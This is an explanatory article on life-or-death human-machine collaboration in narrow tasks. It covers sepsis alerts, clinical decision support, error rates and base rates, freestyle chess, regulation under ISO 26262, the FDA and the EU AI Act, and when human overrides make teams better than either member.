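# Life-or-death consequences of human-machine collaboration in narrow tasks

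## Human-machine teams and narrow tasks

In human-machine collaboration on narrow tasks, a person and an automated system share a single, well-defined decision, such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a car should brake, or whether a patient on a ward is getting worse. They form a team because both contribute to the outcome, even if the system only displays a number on a screen. Hospitals, car makers, armies and police forces all rely on such teams, and some of the decisions determine whether people live or die.

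Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such flags are usually based on a warning score, which software recalculates from the patient's record and which triggers an alert when it passes a set limit. The charge nurse, who leads the nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove that much fluid, and it might have built up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

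Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story from Hart's side, and Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes the same sequence of events. The hospital would not comment on the case, so the harm Hart believes he averted is his own estimate. The software may have been right about the sepsis, since dialysis patients get infections too. The danger came from the treatment that the protocol prescribed for flagged patients.

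In a Toronto hospital, a man with a cat bite and a fever seemed otherwise fine until a program called CHARTWatch drew attention to his unusually high white blood cell count. According to Future Care Capital, he had cellulitis, a skin infection that can be fatal, and the early alert let the nurses give him antibiotics promptly.

Cases like these raise the questions of when such a team's decisions are life-or-death and in which domains the stakes are highest. Roughly, a decision is safety-critical when an error in it can kill or seriously injure someone before anything corrects it. Whether the error is corrected in time depends a good deal on how the person and the machine divide the work.

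### Narrow tasks and general machines

A narrow task is a single, well-defined decision or action, such as reading one scan, keeping a car in its lane, or deciding whether a patient is developing sepsis. The term excludes broader work such as running a hospital ward.

"Narrow" describes the task here, and the machine can be of almost any kind. Some scores that warn of a patient's deterioration need no computer. A nurse can calculate NEWS, a widely used one, by adding up points for vital signs. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCART, a machine-learning score, predicted deterioration best, but NEWS did better than the other two AI scores.

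GPT-4o is at the opposite end of the range from NEWS. It is a large language model, the kind of general program that powers chatbots. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses it in a tool named AI Consult. The clinician types notes as usual, and the model checks them in the background at set points in the visit, such as the choice of tests, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a traffic-light display in which green means no action is needed, yellow gives advice, and red means the clinician must review the matter before going on. GPT-4o can write a poem or a computer program, but at each of these points it has the narrow task of judging whether the clinician's last entry needs a second look.

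In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician says an AI tool helped her catch a child's heart condition that she would otherwise have missed. Judging whether the tool improves outcomes requires a comparison group, which a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics provided. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, a difference that epocrates reports as not significant. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and make more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

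Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose a system's autonomy, or how much it may do without asking, independently of its capability. A program that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable one may have to consult its user before every step. The first version of Penda's tool gave feedback only when a clinician asked, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then gave the tool more autonomy by rebuilding it to run in every visit without being asked.

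### Five forms of collaboration

Engineers have long ranked human-machine collaboration by level of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank, who created a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Such scales are useful for showing how much the machine does, but when a life depends on the result, it matters more who acts first and who can still stop the action. Five forms of collaboration differ on those two points.

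The most familiar form is advice on a single case. A program marks a suspicious area on an X-ray, and a radiologist writes the diagnosis. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 105 studies that separates "AI-first" assistance, in which the person sees the machine's answer before deciding, from "AI-follow" assistance, in which the person forms a judgement before seeing it. Penda's tool is of the second type. In both, nothing happens to the patient until the clinician acts, so the clinician can stop a bad recommendation by ignoring it. The clinician may also have good reason to ignore it. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program that analyses X-rays has only the pixels, while the radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical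 record.

An alarm system monitors many patients continuously and, without being asked, interrupts someone who may have been thinking about something else. After a high-risk alert from CHARTWatch, senior staff assess the patient right away and nurses watch the patient closely, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). In principle, the staff can look at the patient and decide to do nothing more.

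In practice a protocol may take that choice away from the person at the bedside, as one nearly did in Hart's case. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she doubted, and the test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she believed she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could be disciplined if she was wrong. The hospital replied that its protocols recommend such tests but do not require them, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards. A nurse who believes she cannot refuse will still act much as if the rules forbade it. This form of collaboration also provides no check on cases the machine misses, because without an alert there is no action for anyone to question.

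In supervision, the machine keeps acting unless a person stops it. In partial driving automation, for example, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and stay responsible. The driver can stop the machine by braking or taking the wheel, but has to notice the need in time. The radiologist is in the opposite position, because the machine's advice has no effect unless the radiologist acts on it. *Humanwashing* (2026), an essay on claims of human control over AI, cites a similar distinction between systems in which people intervene while the AI runs the process and systems in which people decide while the AI assists.

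Under approval, which falls between advice and supervision, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person's decision. In military targeting, software may propose a building as a target, and an officer accepts or rejects it before anyone fires. The software therefore selects which targets the officer reviews. Approval can also be looser. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the system consults a user in the role of "approver" only when it gets stuck or reaches a kind of action that someone has marked in advance as risky. It takes all other actions without asking. A system with "human approval" may therefore ask about every action or about very few.

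A risk score sorts a whole group of people at once. Police may score reports of domestic violence and give more protection to the people with higher scores. Unity Health Toronto (2023) describes a surgical ward where charge nurses receive a report every morning and evening that places each patient at low, medium or high risk. "I will start my shift with that high alert patient," says Ruth Mega, a charge nurse on the ward. The scores set the initial order, and staff can depart from it whenever they have reason to. But they may never learn of that reason, because a low score directs their attention away from a person the software may have misjudged. The same software also alerts the ward when a patient's status changes to high, so a single program can both score risk and raise alarms.

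It is often hard to tell which form a given system takes. Woolley and colleagues had two human reviewers and six language models classify 15 clinical trials from their entries in a public registry. According to the combined classifications, the machine went first and a person decided in 13 of the trials. But the reviewers and models agreed least on whether people were overseeing a machine that acted and whether the machine came second, because the registry entries often left the order and the oversight unclear.

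### Sensitivity, false alarms and base rates

A machine that judges whether a condition is present can miss it when it is there or flag it when it is not, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the machine flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the condition that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that have the condition.

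Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, supply real numbers for all three. They studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American product that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It ran in three hospitals near Boston without showing its output to staff, so they could not react to it. With the alarm threshold at 25, the hospital stays divided as follows, with the counts for patients without sepsis calculated from the study's published rates.

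| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis | 650 | 399 | 1,049 |
| No sepsis | about 3,830 | about 27,070 | 30,902 |
| All stays | about 4,480 | about 27,470 | 31,951 |

The sensitivity is 650 out of 1,049, or 62%. The false-alarm rate is about 3,830 out of 30,902, or 12.4%, which sounds tolerable. Yet only 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about one in seven. The cause is the base rate of 3.3%: there are so many more patients without sepsis that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the sick. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

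share of alarms that are true = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, about two in three alarms would be true if 30% of patients had sepsis, and about one in 200 if one patient in a thousand had it.

The formula is harder to apply on real wards because error rates also vary between groups of patients. In the Boston data, sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). Yet only 13.7% of alarms for the older patients were true, against 22.9% for the younger, because the false-alarm rate was 32.2% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger. Had the error rates been the same, alarms for the older patients would have been far more reliable than those for the younger.

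A hospital can change the score at which a sepsis prediction model flags a patient. A lower limit catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms, and no single limit suits every hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same product at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a limit of 14 at one system and 37 at another. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

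The results also depend on what is counted. The table counts each hospital stay once, but the score keeps changing and can pass the limit repeatedly during a stay. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of the alerts were true. That ratio, about 24 false alerts for each true one, is probably closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

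### Freestyle chess

People and machines can work closely together without putting anybody in danger. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Freestyle chess went further and let teams combine any number of people and engines. At worst, a team that makes a bad move loses the game and perhaps some prize money.

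In 2005, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first big freestyle chess tournament using three ordinary computers. The other teams included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the score of the final as 2.5 to 1.5. The powerful Hydra computers were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

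Kasparov later concluded that a good way of working with several engines could make up for weaker chess. One four-game final is weak evidence for that, and the Hydra team told ChessBase that one of its machines was running software installed two days before the event and not fully tested (*Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*). Better evidence comes from *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which reports that in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone, a result known as complementarity.

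That advantage depended on the engines of the day. At first, people handled strategy and engines handled tactics. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports Kasparov's observation that the human role became one of "quality control" as the engines improved. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) cite tournament evidence that results came to depend less on skill at chess and more on skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines. They argue that once the engine is much the stronger player, human intervention during a game does more harm than good on balance, because the person has fewer and fewer chances to improve on the engine's move but can still make it worse.

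## When a shared decision becomes safety-critical

Deciding whether a patient has sepsis is a life-or-death task with or without software. The software adds stakes of its own only if it changes what somebody does. In the Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues, the staff never saw the Epic Sepsis Model's scores, so the collaboration had no stakes, because the model's output could neither harm patients nor help them. In freestyle chess, engines often change the players' moves, but no life depends on those moves.

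A shared decision is safety-critical when an error in it can kill or seriously injure someone. Almost any error can kill through some chain of accidents, so "can" needs a stricter meaning here. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interprets the EU's law on AI, sets a sensible limit by requiring that a failure be more than a theoretical possibility and that it endanger people or property in the setting where the product operates.

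### What raises the stakes

Severity is how badly an error can hurt someone, from a bruise to death. Irreversibility is how much of the harm remains after someone notices the mistake. The two often go together, as when a bomb hits the wrong house and it is too late to stop the attack. But giving intravenous fluid to the wrong patient can put them in grave danger, and a nurse who notices in time can still stop the drip.

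The time available to correct an error runs from the wrong decision until no one can prevent the harm. If a radiologist overlooks a small tumour, there may be months in which another scan can find it, while a driver whose car steers towards a barrier at motorway speed has a second or two to correct the steering.

Later checks help only to the extent that they are independent, so that the second person can catch what the first missed. Suppose two doctors read the same scans, one after the other, and each overlooks 20% of tumours. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of tumours go undetected. If they overlook the same tumours, perhaps because both look mainly where the same program has marked the scans, 20% go undetected, as many as with one doctor.

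The number of people exposed matters because machines repeat their errors. A badly chosen setting in a popular program reaches every hospital that installs it, so it can harm far more patients than one doctor's bad habit. The health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed very different alarm limits to catch the same share of sepsis cases. If a vendor had shipped one system's high limit to all of them, others would have missed many more cases.

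These features multiply, so the risk is low when any one of them is close to zero. Harmless errors stay harmless however many people they reach, and potentially deadly errors do little damage if someone reliably catches them.

### How advice can cost a life

The case that machine advice on a narrow task can kill has four premises:

1. Advice changes some decisions.
2. Some of those changes replace a right decision with a wrong one.
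3. Nothing corrects some of the resulting errors in time.
4. Some of the uncorrected errors kill.

If all four premises hold, some people die who would have lived if the human decision-maker had acted alone. Each premise must apply to the cases picked out by the one before it. For example, a machine could often mislead people in a field where errors are often fatal, yet cause no deaths if it misled them only in cases where errors are harmless.

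A machine's advice can change a person's decisions. Penda's tool, for example, improved clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans. How much the advice changes a decision depends on reliance, the extent to which the person lets the machine's output settle it.

Some of the changes will be for the worse unless people follow the machine only when it is right. That would require them to recognise every error it makes, which is hard for someone who wanted advice. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. Outside the laboratory, the charge nurse in Henderson stood by the order for fluids even though the patient had a dialysis catheter.

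Domains probably differ most in whether anything corrects the error in time. Hart's patient had two safeguards, a nurse who was willing to refuse an order and a physician who happened to overhear the argument, but nobody had designed either as a check. Whether an uncorrected error kills depends on the task, and clinicians can often describe in advance how it could kill, as Hart did when he worried about fluid in the woman's lungs.

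The argument includes no numbers, and an equally sound argument shows that advice can also save lives. Advice turns some wrong decisions into right ones, and some of those errors would otherwise have gone uncorrected and killed someone. The Toronto man with the infected cat bite may be an example.

### Three objections

A machine that only advises can still contribute to a death, even though a person makes the decision. Each bad output the person rejects means one fewer bad decision, but the collaboration is safe only if people reject nearly all the bad outputs, and this has to be established separately for each team. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, in the European Commission's view, a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is because classification depends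 on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change.

A program that answers a single question can still have enormous consequences if its answer is wrong. EU law partly reflects the opposing view, that a narrow task limits the possible damage. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that some systems can escape the high-risk category if they perform "a narrow procedural task". Under that wording, the task must be procedural as well as narrow.

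The European Commission illustrates this with two programs that save energy in household heating. One adjusts how a gas appliance burns its fuel, and the other plans when the heating comes on. Both tasks are narrow. If the planning program fails, the residents are cold or pay a higher bill, but a failure in the combustion program could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire if the appliance's design allows it.

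The remaining objection is that it is unfair to count only the deaths machines cause, because people also make fatal errors without them. This is right. The deaths caused by machine advice are a poor reason to get rid of it if more people would die without it. The decision should therefore depend on a comparison of deaths with and without the advice.

### Counting deaths on both sides

Take *N* decisions. Let *a* be the share that the machine turns from right to wrong and *b* the share that it turns from wrong to right. Let *u* be the chance that no later check catches an error, and *h* the chance that an uncaught error kills. Then

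net extra deaths = *N* × (*a* − *b*) × *u* × *h*.

A negative result means that the machine prevents more deaths than it causes. In the formula, *N* accounts for the number of people exposed, *u* for the time left and the independence of later checks, and *h* for severity and irreversibility. The formula also accounts for the human making the final decision, because *a* and *b* count final decisions rather than outputs. A wrong output that the person rejects adds nothing to *a*, and a correct output that the person ignores adds nothing to *b*.

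In a hypothetical case, a group of hospitals makes 100,000 decisions with a machine's help. The machine turns 0.5% of them from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right. Later checks miss one error in five, and one uncaught error in twenty kills a patient.

| | Errors the machine adds | Errors the machine removes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions changed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Of these, errors that later checks would miss | 100 | 300 |
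| Of these, errors that would kill | 5 | 15 |

The machine causes five deaths and prevents fifteen, for a net saving of ten lives. But the net figure does not show how many lives depend on the machine. If *a* and *b* were both 1.5%, the machine would cause fifteen deaths and prevent fifteen. The formula would give zero, even though the machine determined whether thirty people lived or died.

The formula also assumes that the added and removed errors are equally dangerous, which is often false. Missing a case of sepsis is probably deadlier, on average, than giving antibiotics to someone who did not need them. Suppose the errors the machine removes are mostly unnecessary treatments, and only one in a hundred would have killed the patient if uncaught. The machine then prevents three deaths instead of fifteen. It still causes five, so two more people die than without it, even though it removes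 three errors for every one it adds.

A less obvious assumption is that the machine doesn't affect the later checks. Suppose unaided staff in the invented hospitals get 4.5% of decisions wrong, which leads to 45 deaths, and the machine lowers the error rate to 3.5% and the deaths to 35. Suppose also that the people who make the later checks hear how good the machine is and relax a little, so that they miss 30% of errors instead of 20%. Deaths then rise to 52.5, more than the 45 without the machine. The first decisions are still more accurate than before, so researchers who measured only that accuracy would conclude that the machine had helped.

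Measuring *a* and *b* is also hard, because both depend on what the person would have decided alone. With "AI-follow" assistance, researchers can compare the person's first judgement with the final decision and, once they know the correct answer, count the changes that fixed an error and those that introduced one. A randomised trial that compares patient outcomes shows only the net effect. The similar rates of treatment failure in the Penda trial could mean that the tool changed very few outcomes, or that it helped about as many patients as it harmed.

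### The people behind the net figure

In the invented case, the machine saves fifteen people, but five others die who would have lived if the staff had decided alone. The net gain of ten lives does not compensate those five.

There is still a good argument for using the machine. Before any decision, a patient's risk of dying from an error is 45 in 100,000 without the machine and 35 in 100,000 with it. Every patient who does not yet know how their case will turn out therefore has reason to want the machine, including the five who will turn out to be unlucky.

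That argument holds only if the risk is spread fairly evenly. Suppose all five new deaths occur in a group of 10,000 patients whose type of case the program handles badly, and none of the fifteen people it saves belongs to this group. The group's risk of death goes up by one in 2,000, while everyone else's goes down by one in 6,000. These 10,000 patients have reason to refuse the program, because the others are in effect asking them to accept a higher risk of death for a benefit they do not share. But if the hospital can identify them in advance, it can switch the program off for them, which avoids the five deaths and still saves the fifteen lives.

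This makes it worth measuring *a* and *b* separately for different groups of patients. Error rates often differ between groups. The sepsis model in Boston raised false alarms far more often for old patients than for young ones, so any harm from unnecessary treatment would have fallen mostly on old patients.

Individual stories are a poor guide to how many deaths wrong alerts cause or how many correct ones prevent. When a patient dies after a wrong alert, there is a record of the alert, and the family may ask questions. But if a correct alert saves a patient, usually nobody can be sure that the staff would have missed the problem without it. Cases that the machine misses are even harder to trace.

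### Where engineers and regulators draw the line

Before anyone can measure how many deaths a system causes or prevents, regulators and engineers have to decide whether it needs strict scrutiny. They therefore base their thresholds on how much harm an error could do and mostly leave out the benefits. That is reasonable for a rule that only settles who must show that a product is safe, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to use the product.

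#### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes how engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity has four classes, from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure, the probability of being in a situation where the hazard matters, has five classes, from "incredible" to "high probability". Controllability has four classes, from "controllable in general" to "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Together, the ratings determine which of four safety levels the hazard requires, if any. IEC 61508, an older standard for industrial systems, uses levels that depend only on the probability of failure.

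The three scales roughly match the formula. Severity corresponds to *h*, exposure to part of *N*, and controllability to *u*, because a driver who can easily regain control will prevent most crashes. But controllability means control by the driver, who is half of the team. When a system keeps the car in its lane, the driver's readiness to step in may depend on how well the system has been working. A rating based on an alert driver will understate the danger if hours of smooth steering have made the driver less alert. Engineers face this problem in practice, since the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has used the standard to work out safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system.

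#### Medical software: the FDA

American law draws its line elsewhere. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law takes some software that advises clinicians out of that category. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss.
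- It supports a clinician's decision without dictating it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation.

The agency revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. The older version placed the rule about urgent decisions under the criterion on supporting the clinician. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency now falls under the criterion on independent review. The change makes the reasoning clearer, because a clinician may have every fact needed to check a recommendation but no time to check it before the patient needs treatment. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the criterion and remains a device under the agency's oversight.

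Several paired examples in the guidance differ mainly in how much time is left to correct a mistake. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will oversee the same program if the prediction is for a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. It treats advice on chronic back pain more leniently than advice on acute back pain after an injury. The distinction holds even when both programs predict death. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against a program that estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant, as long as it helps with planning before the operation. It will fully oversee a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can step up care immediately.

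By the same logic, Faruq and Deoras list an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device. A program that looks for tumours on a scan is also a device because it analyses an image, even if the radiologist has hours to decide.

The FDA bases its concern about urgency on automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong output when one's own judgement or other evidence pointed to the right answer. The FDA also uses the term for failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. According to its guidance, the bias grows when action is urgent because the user has too little time to weigh other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls this controversial, noting that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the agency's only citation is a 2004 aerospace paper.

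Cooley is right that one old paper from another field is thin support for a rule that covers so much software. Cooley's other point is weaker, because the law requires physicians to audit the program, and a physician who is good at deciding quickly is not necessarily good at auditing quickly.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two routes into its high-risk category. Under one, an AI system must be a product covered by other EU safety laws, such as a lift, gas appliance or medical device, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

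The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency do not qualify. However, under the next paragraph of the law, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, so a manufacturer cannot exempt such a system by calling it an assistant.

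Whether a human-machine team's decision is safety-critical depends heavily on what counts as failure. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 include incorrect outputs, both missed cases and false alarms, along with delays and performance that drifts over time. Under this definition, a program that confidently gives a wrong answer has failed even if it never crashes. The guidelines are not yet final, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

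However, the requirement for outside assessment leaves a gap. A component whose failure could kill someone is not high-risk by this route if the manufacturer is allowed to certify the product without an outside body, because the classification depends as much on existing product law as on danger.

The other route is a list of uses. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, it includes biometrics, law enforcement, migration, and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Some listed uses, such as sifting job applications, threaten people's rights far more than their lives, so "high-risk" in the Act is a wider idea than safety-critical.

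A system on the list can still be exempt if its part in the decision is minor enough, such as doing only preparatory work. Freshfields notes that the nature and degree of human involvement may help a company to argue this. EU law therefore counts the person's involvement only as evidence that the machine has little influence. By contrast, a driver's ability to take control counts in a system's favour under ISO 26262, as does a clinician's having time to check under the FDA's approach.

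General-purpose models can fall into the category too. If a company presents a model as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the model's intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples promote them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The July amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

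## When a team is more accurate than either member

A doctor who works with a program can become more accurate and still be less accurate than the program alone. A team achieves augmentation if it is more accurate than the unaided person, and complementarity if it is also more accurate than the machine alone.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it in terms of loss, a measure of how far decisions fall from the truth. Let *H*, *M* and *T* be the average losses of the person, the machine and the team on the same cases. The team achieves complementarity when

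*T* < min(*H*, *M*).

If all errors count equally, the loss is the error rate. The formula for net extra deaths compares the team with the unaided person, so it can show only augmentation.

Complementarity is possible because people and machines err on different cases. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 decisions. The machine gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but both are wrong on only 5. A team that chose the right answer whenever either member had it would make 5 errors. The team in the example makes 9, which is 4 fewer than the machine alone. In principle, a team could also solve some of the 5 cases that both members get wrong. If a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the program finds no cancer, the radiologist might look at the part of the scan that led to the program's answer and correctly diagnose a benign tumour.

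The errors differ because the two members have different information, or process the same information differently. In one of Hemmer and colleagues' experiments, people estimated house prices with help from a model that had only a table of facts about each house. The people could also see a photograph, and the teams' estimates were more accurate than those of either the people or the model alone.

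### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from three facts about each case: whether the person's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision were each right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, gives eight possible patterns.

| Pattern | Person at first | Machine | Final decision | What happened |
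|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | A shared right answer stands |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | The team abandons a shared right answer |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | The person rightly overrides the machine |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | The person gives up a right answer |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | The person accepts the machine's correction |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | The person wrongly overrides the machine |
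| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | The team finds an answer that neither had |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | The error stands |

Automation bias leads to pattern 100, and under-reliance leads to pattern 010. But the patterns record only results, so they can't show why a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis. The doctor may have deferred to the machine without thinking, or may have had a decent reason to find its answer more convincing.

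### Settling disagreements

Suppose the team never departs from an answer on which the person and the machine agree. Patterns 110 and 001 then never occur, and everything depends on the disagreements. Writing *P* for the share of cases that follow a pattern,

team's accuracy − machine's accuracy = *P*(101) − *P*(010)

team's accuracy − person's accuracy = *P*(011) − *P*(100).

The first difference is positive when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, which is human correction. The second is positive when the machine is right in most of the disagreements where the team adopts the machine's answer, which Campagner and colleagues call algorithmic correction. If the team keeps every answer that both members agree on, it is more accurate than either member exactly when both conditions hold.

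When the machine is the more accurate member, a person can make the team more accurate than either member just by correcting the machine's errors. These corrections improve accuracy only if more than half of the person's overrides are right.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the person and the machine are both right in 720, only the person is right in 80, only the machine is right in 160, and both are wrong in 40. The person alone gets 800 right, and the machine alone gets 880.

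| The person's behaviour | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Team's correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 880 |
| Overrides badly | 10 | 30 | 860 |
| Overrides well | 40 | 30 | 890 |
| Overrides perfectly | 80 | 0 | 960 |

In the second row, the person corrects only 10 of the 80 answers that the machine had wrong and wrongly overrides 30 of the 160 it had right, so the team does worse than the machine alone. In the third row, the person also makes 30 wrong overrides but corrects 40 of the 80, and the team beats both members. Both teams are far better than the unaided person, so researchers who never tested the machine alone would count both as successes.

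The reliability of overrides, like that of alarms, depends on a base rate. Here the person is right in 80 of the 240 disagreements, so someone who overrode the machine at random would be wrong two times out of three. The team can achieve complementarity only if the person spots the machine's errors well enough to overcome those odds.

It gets harder for a team to beat the machine as the machine improves. Suppose a new version gets 960 cases right, while the person still gets 800. Both are right in 780 cases, only the person in 20, only the machine in 180, and neither in 20. Suppose also that the person is exactly as good at overriding as in the third row, keeping half of the answers that only the person had right and spoiling 19% of those that only the machine had right. The person now makes 10 right overrides and about 34 wrong ones. The team gets about 936 cases right, so patients are better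 off than with the old team, which got 890. But the team has lost complementarity, because the machine alone gets 960, even though the person is no worse at the job.

### Broken legs

The idea that a person should overrule a good formula in special cases goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In a 1954 book comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical predictions, he imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

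For the fluid protocol in Henderson, the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed was a broken leg of this kind.

Meehl was sceptical of clinical intuition. In a 1996 preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he cited a count of 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinicians' predictions over the statistical ones. Sometimes a special fact, such as a broken leg, does justify overruling the statistical prediction, but people also see such facts where there are none. A doctor who finds a special reason to overrule the machine in every fifth case is probably inventing most of those reasons.

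Campagner and colleagues make the same distinction formally. Broken-leg cases exist whenever the person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong, as in 80 of the 1,000 cases above. Human correction helps only if the person finds such cases more often than they imagine them.

### Seven clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues then counted the patterns in seven sets of clinical decisions. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's output and made a final decision. The machine was a real AI system for the spinal X-rays and the colorectal lesions, and a simulated one for the rest.

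| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions on endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
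| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The last three teams were more accurate than either member alone. The other four were more accurate than the clinicians alone but not the machine alone, and in each of these teams, the clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overrode the machine. For the small-bowel lesions, most of the overrides would have been right if the clinicians had got eight more of them right.

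The simple version of the theorem does not apply to the spinal X-rays, because the clinicians sometimes changed an answer they shared with the machine. They changed 16 shared answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a net loss of 6 correct decisions. Campagner and colleagues' general condition for a team to be more accurate than either member is that the net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net loss from changing shared answers. The clinicians gained 36 correct decisions by overriding the machine and 33 by accepting its corrections, both well above 6. With only 288 decisions, though, the size of this team's advantage is uncertain.

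Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap". They suggest that when the machine is much better than the person, people come to rely on it too heavily and stop correcting it.

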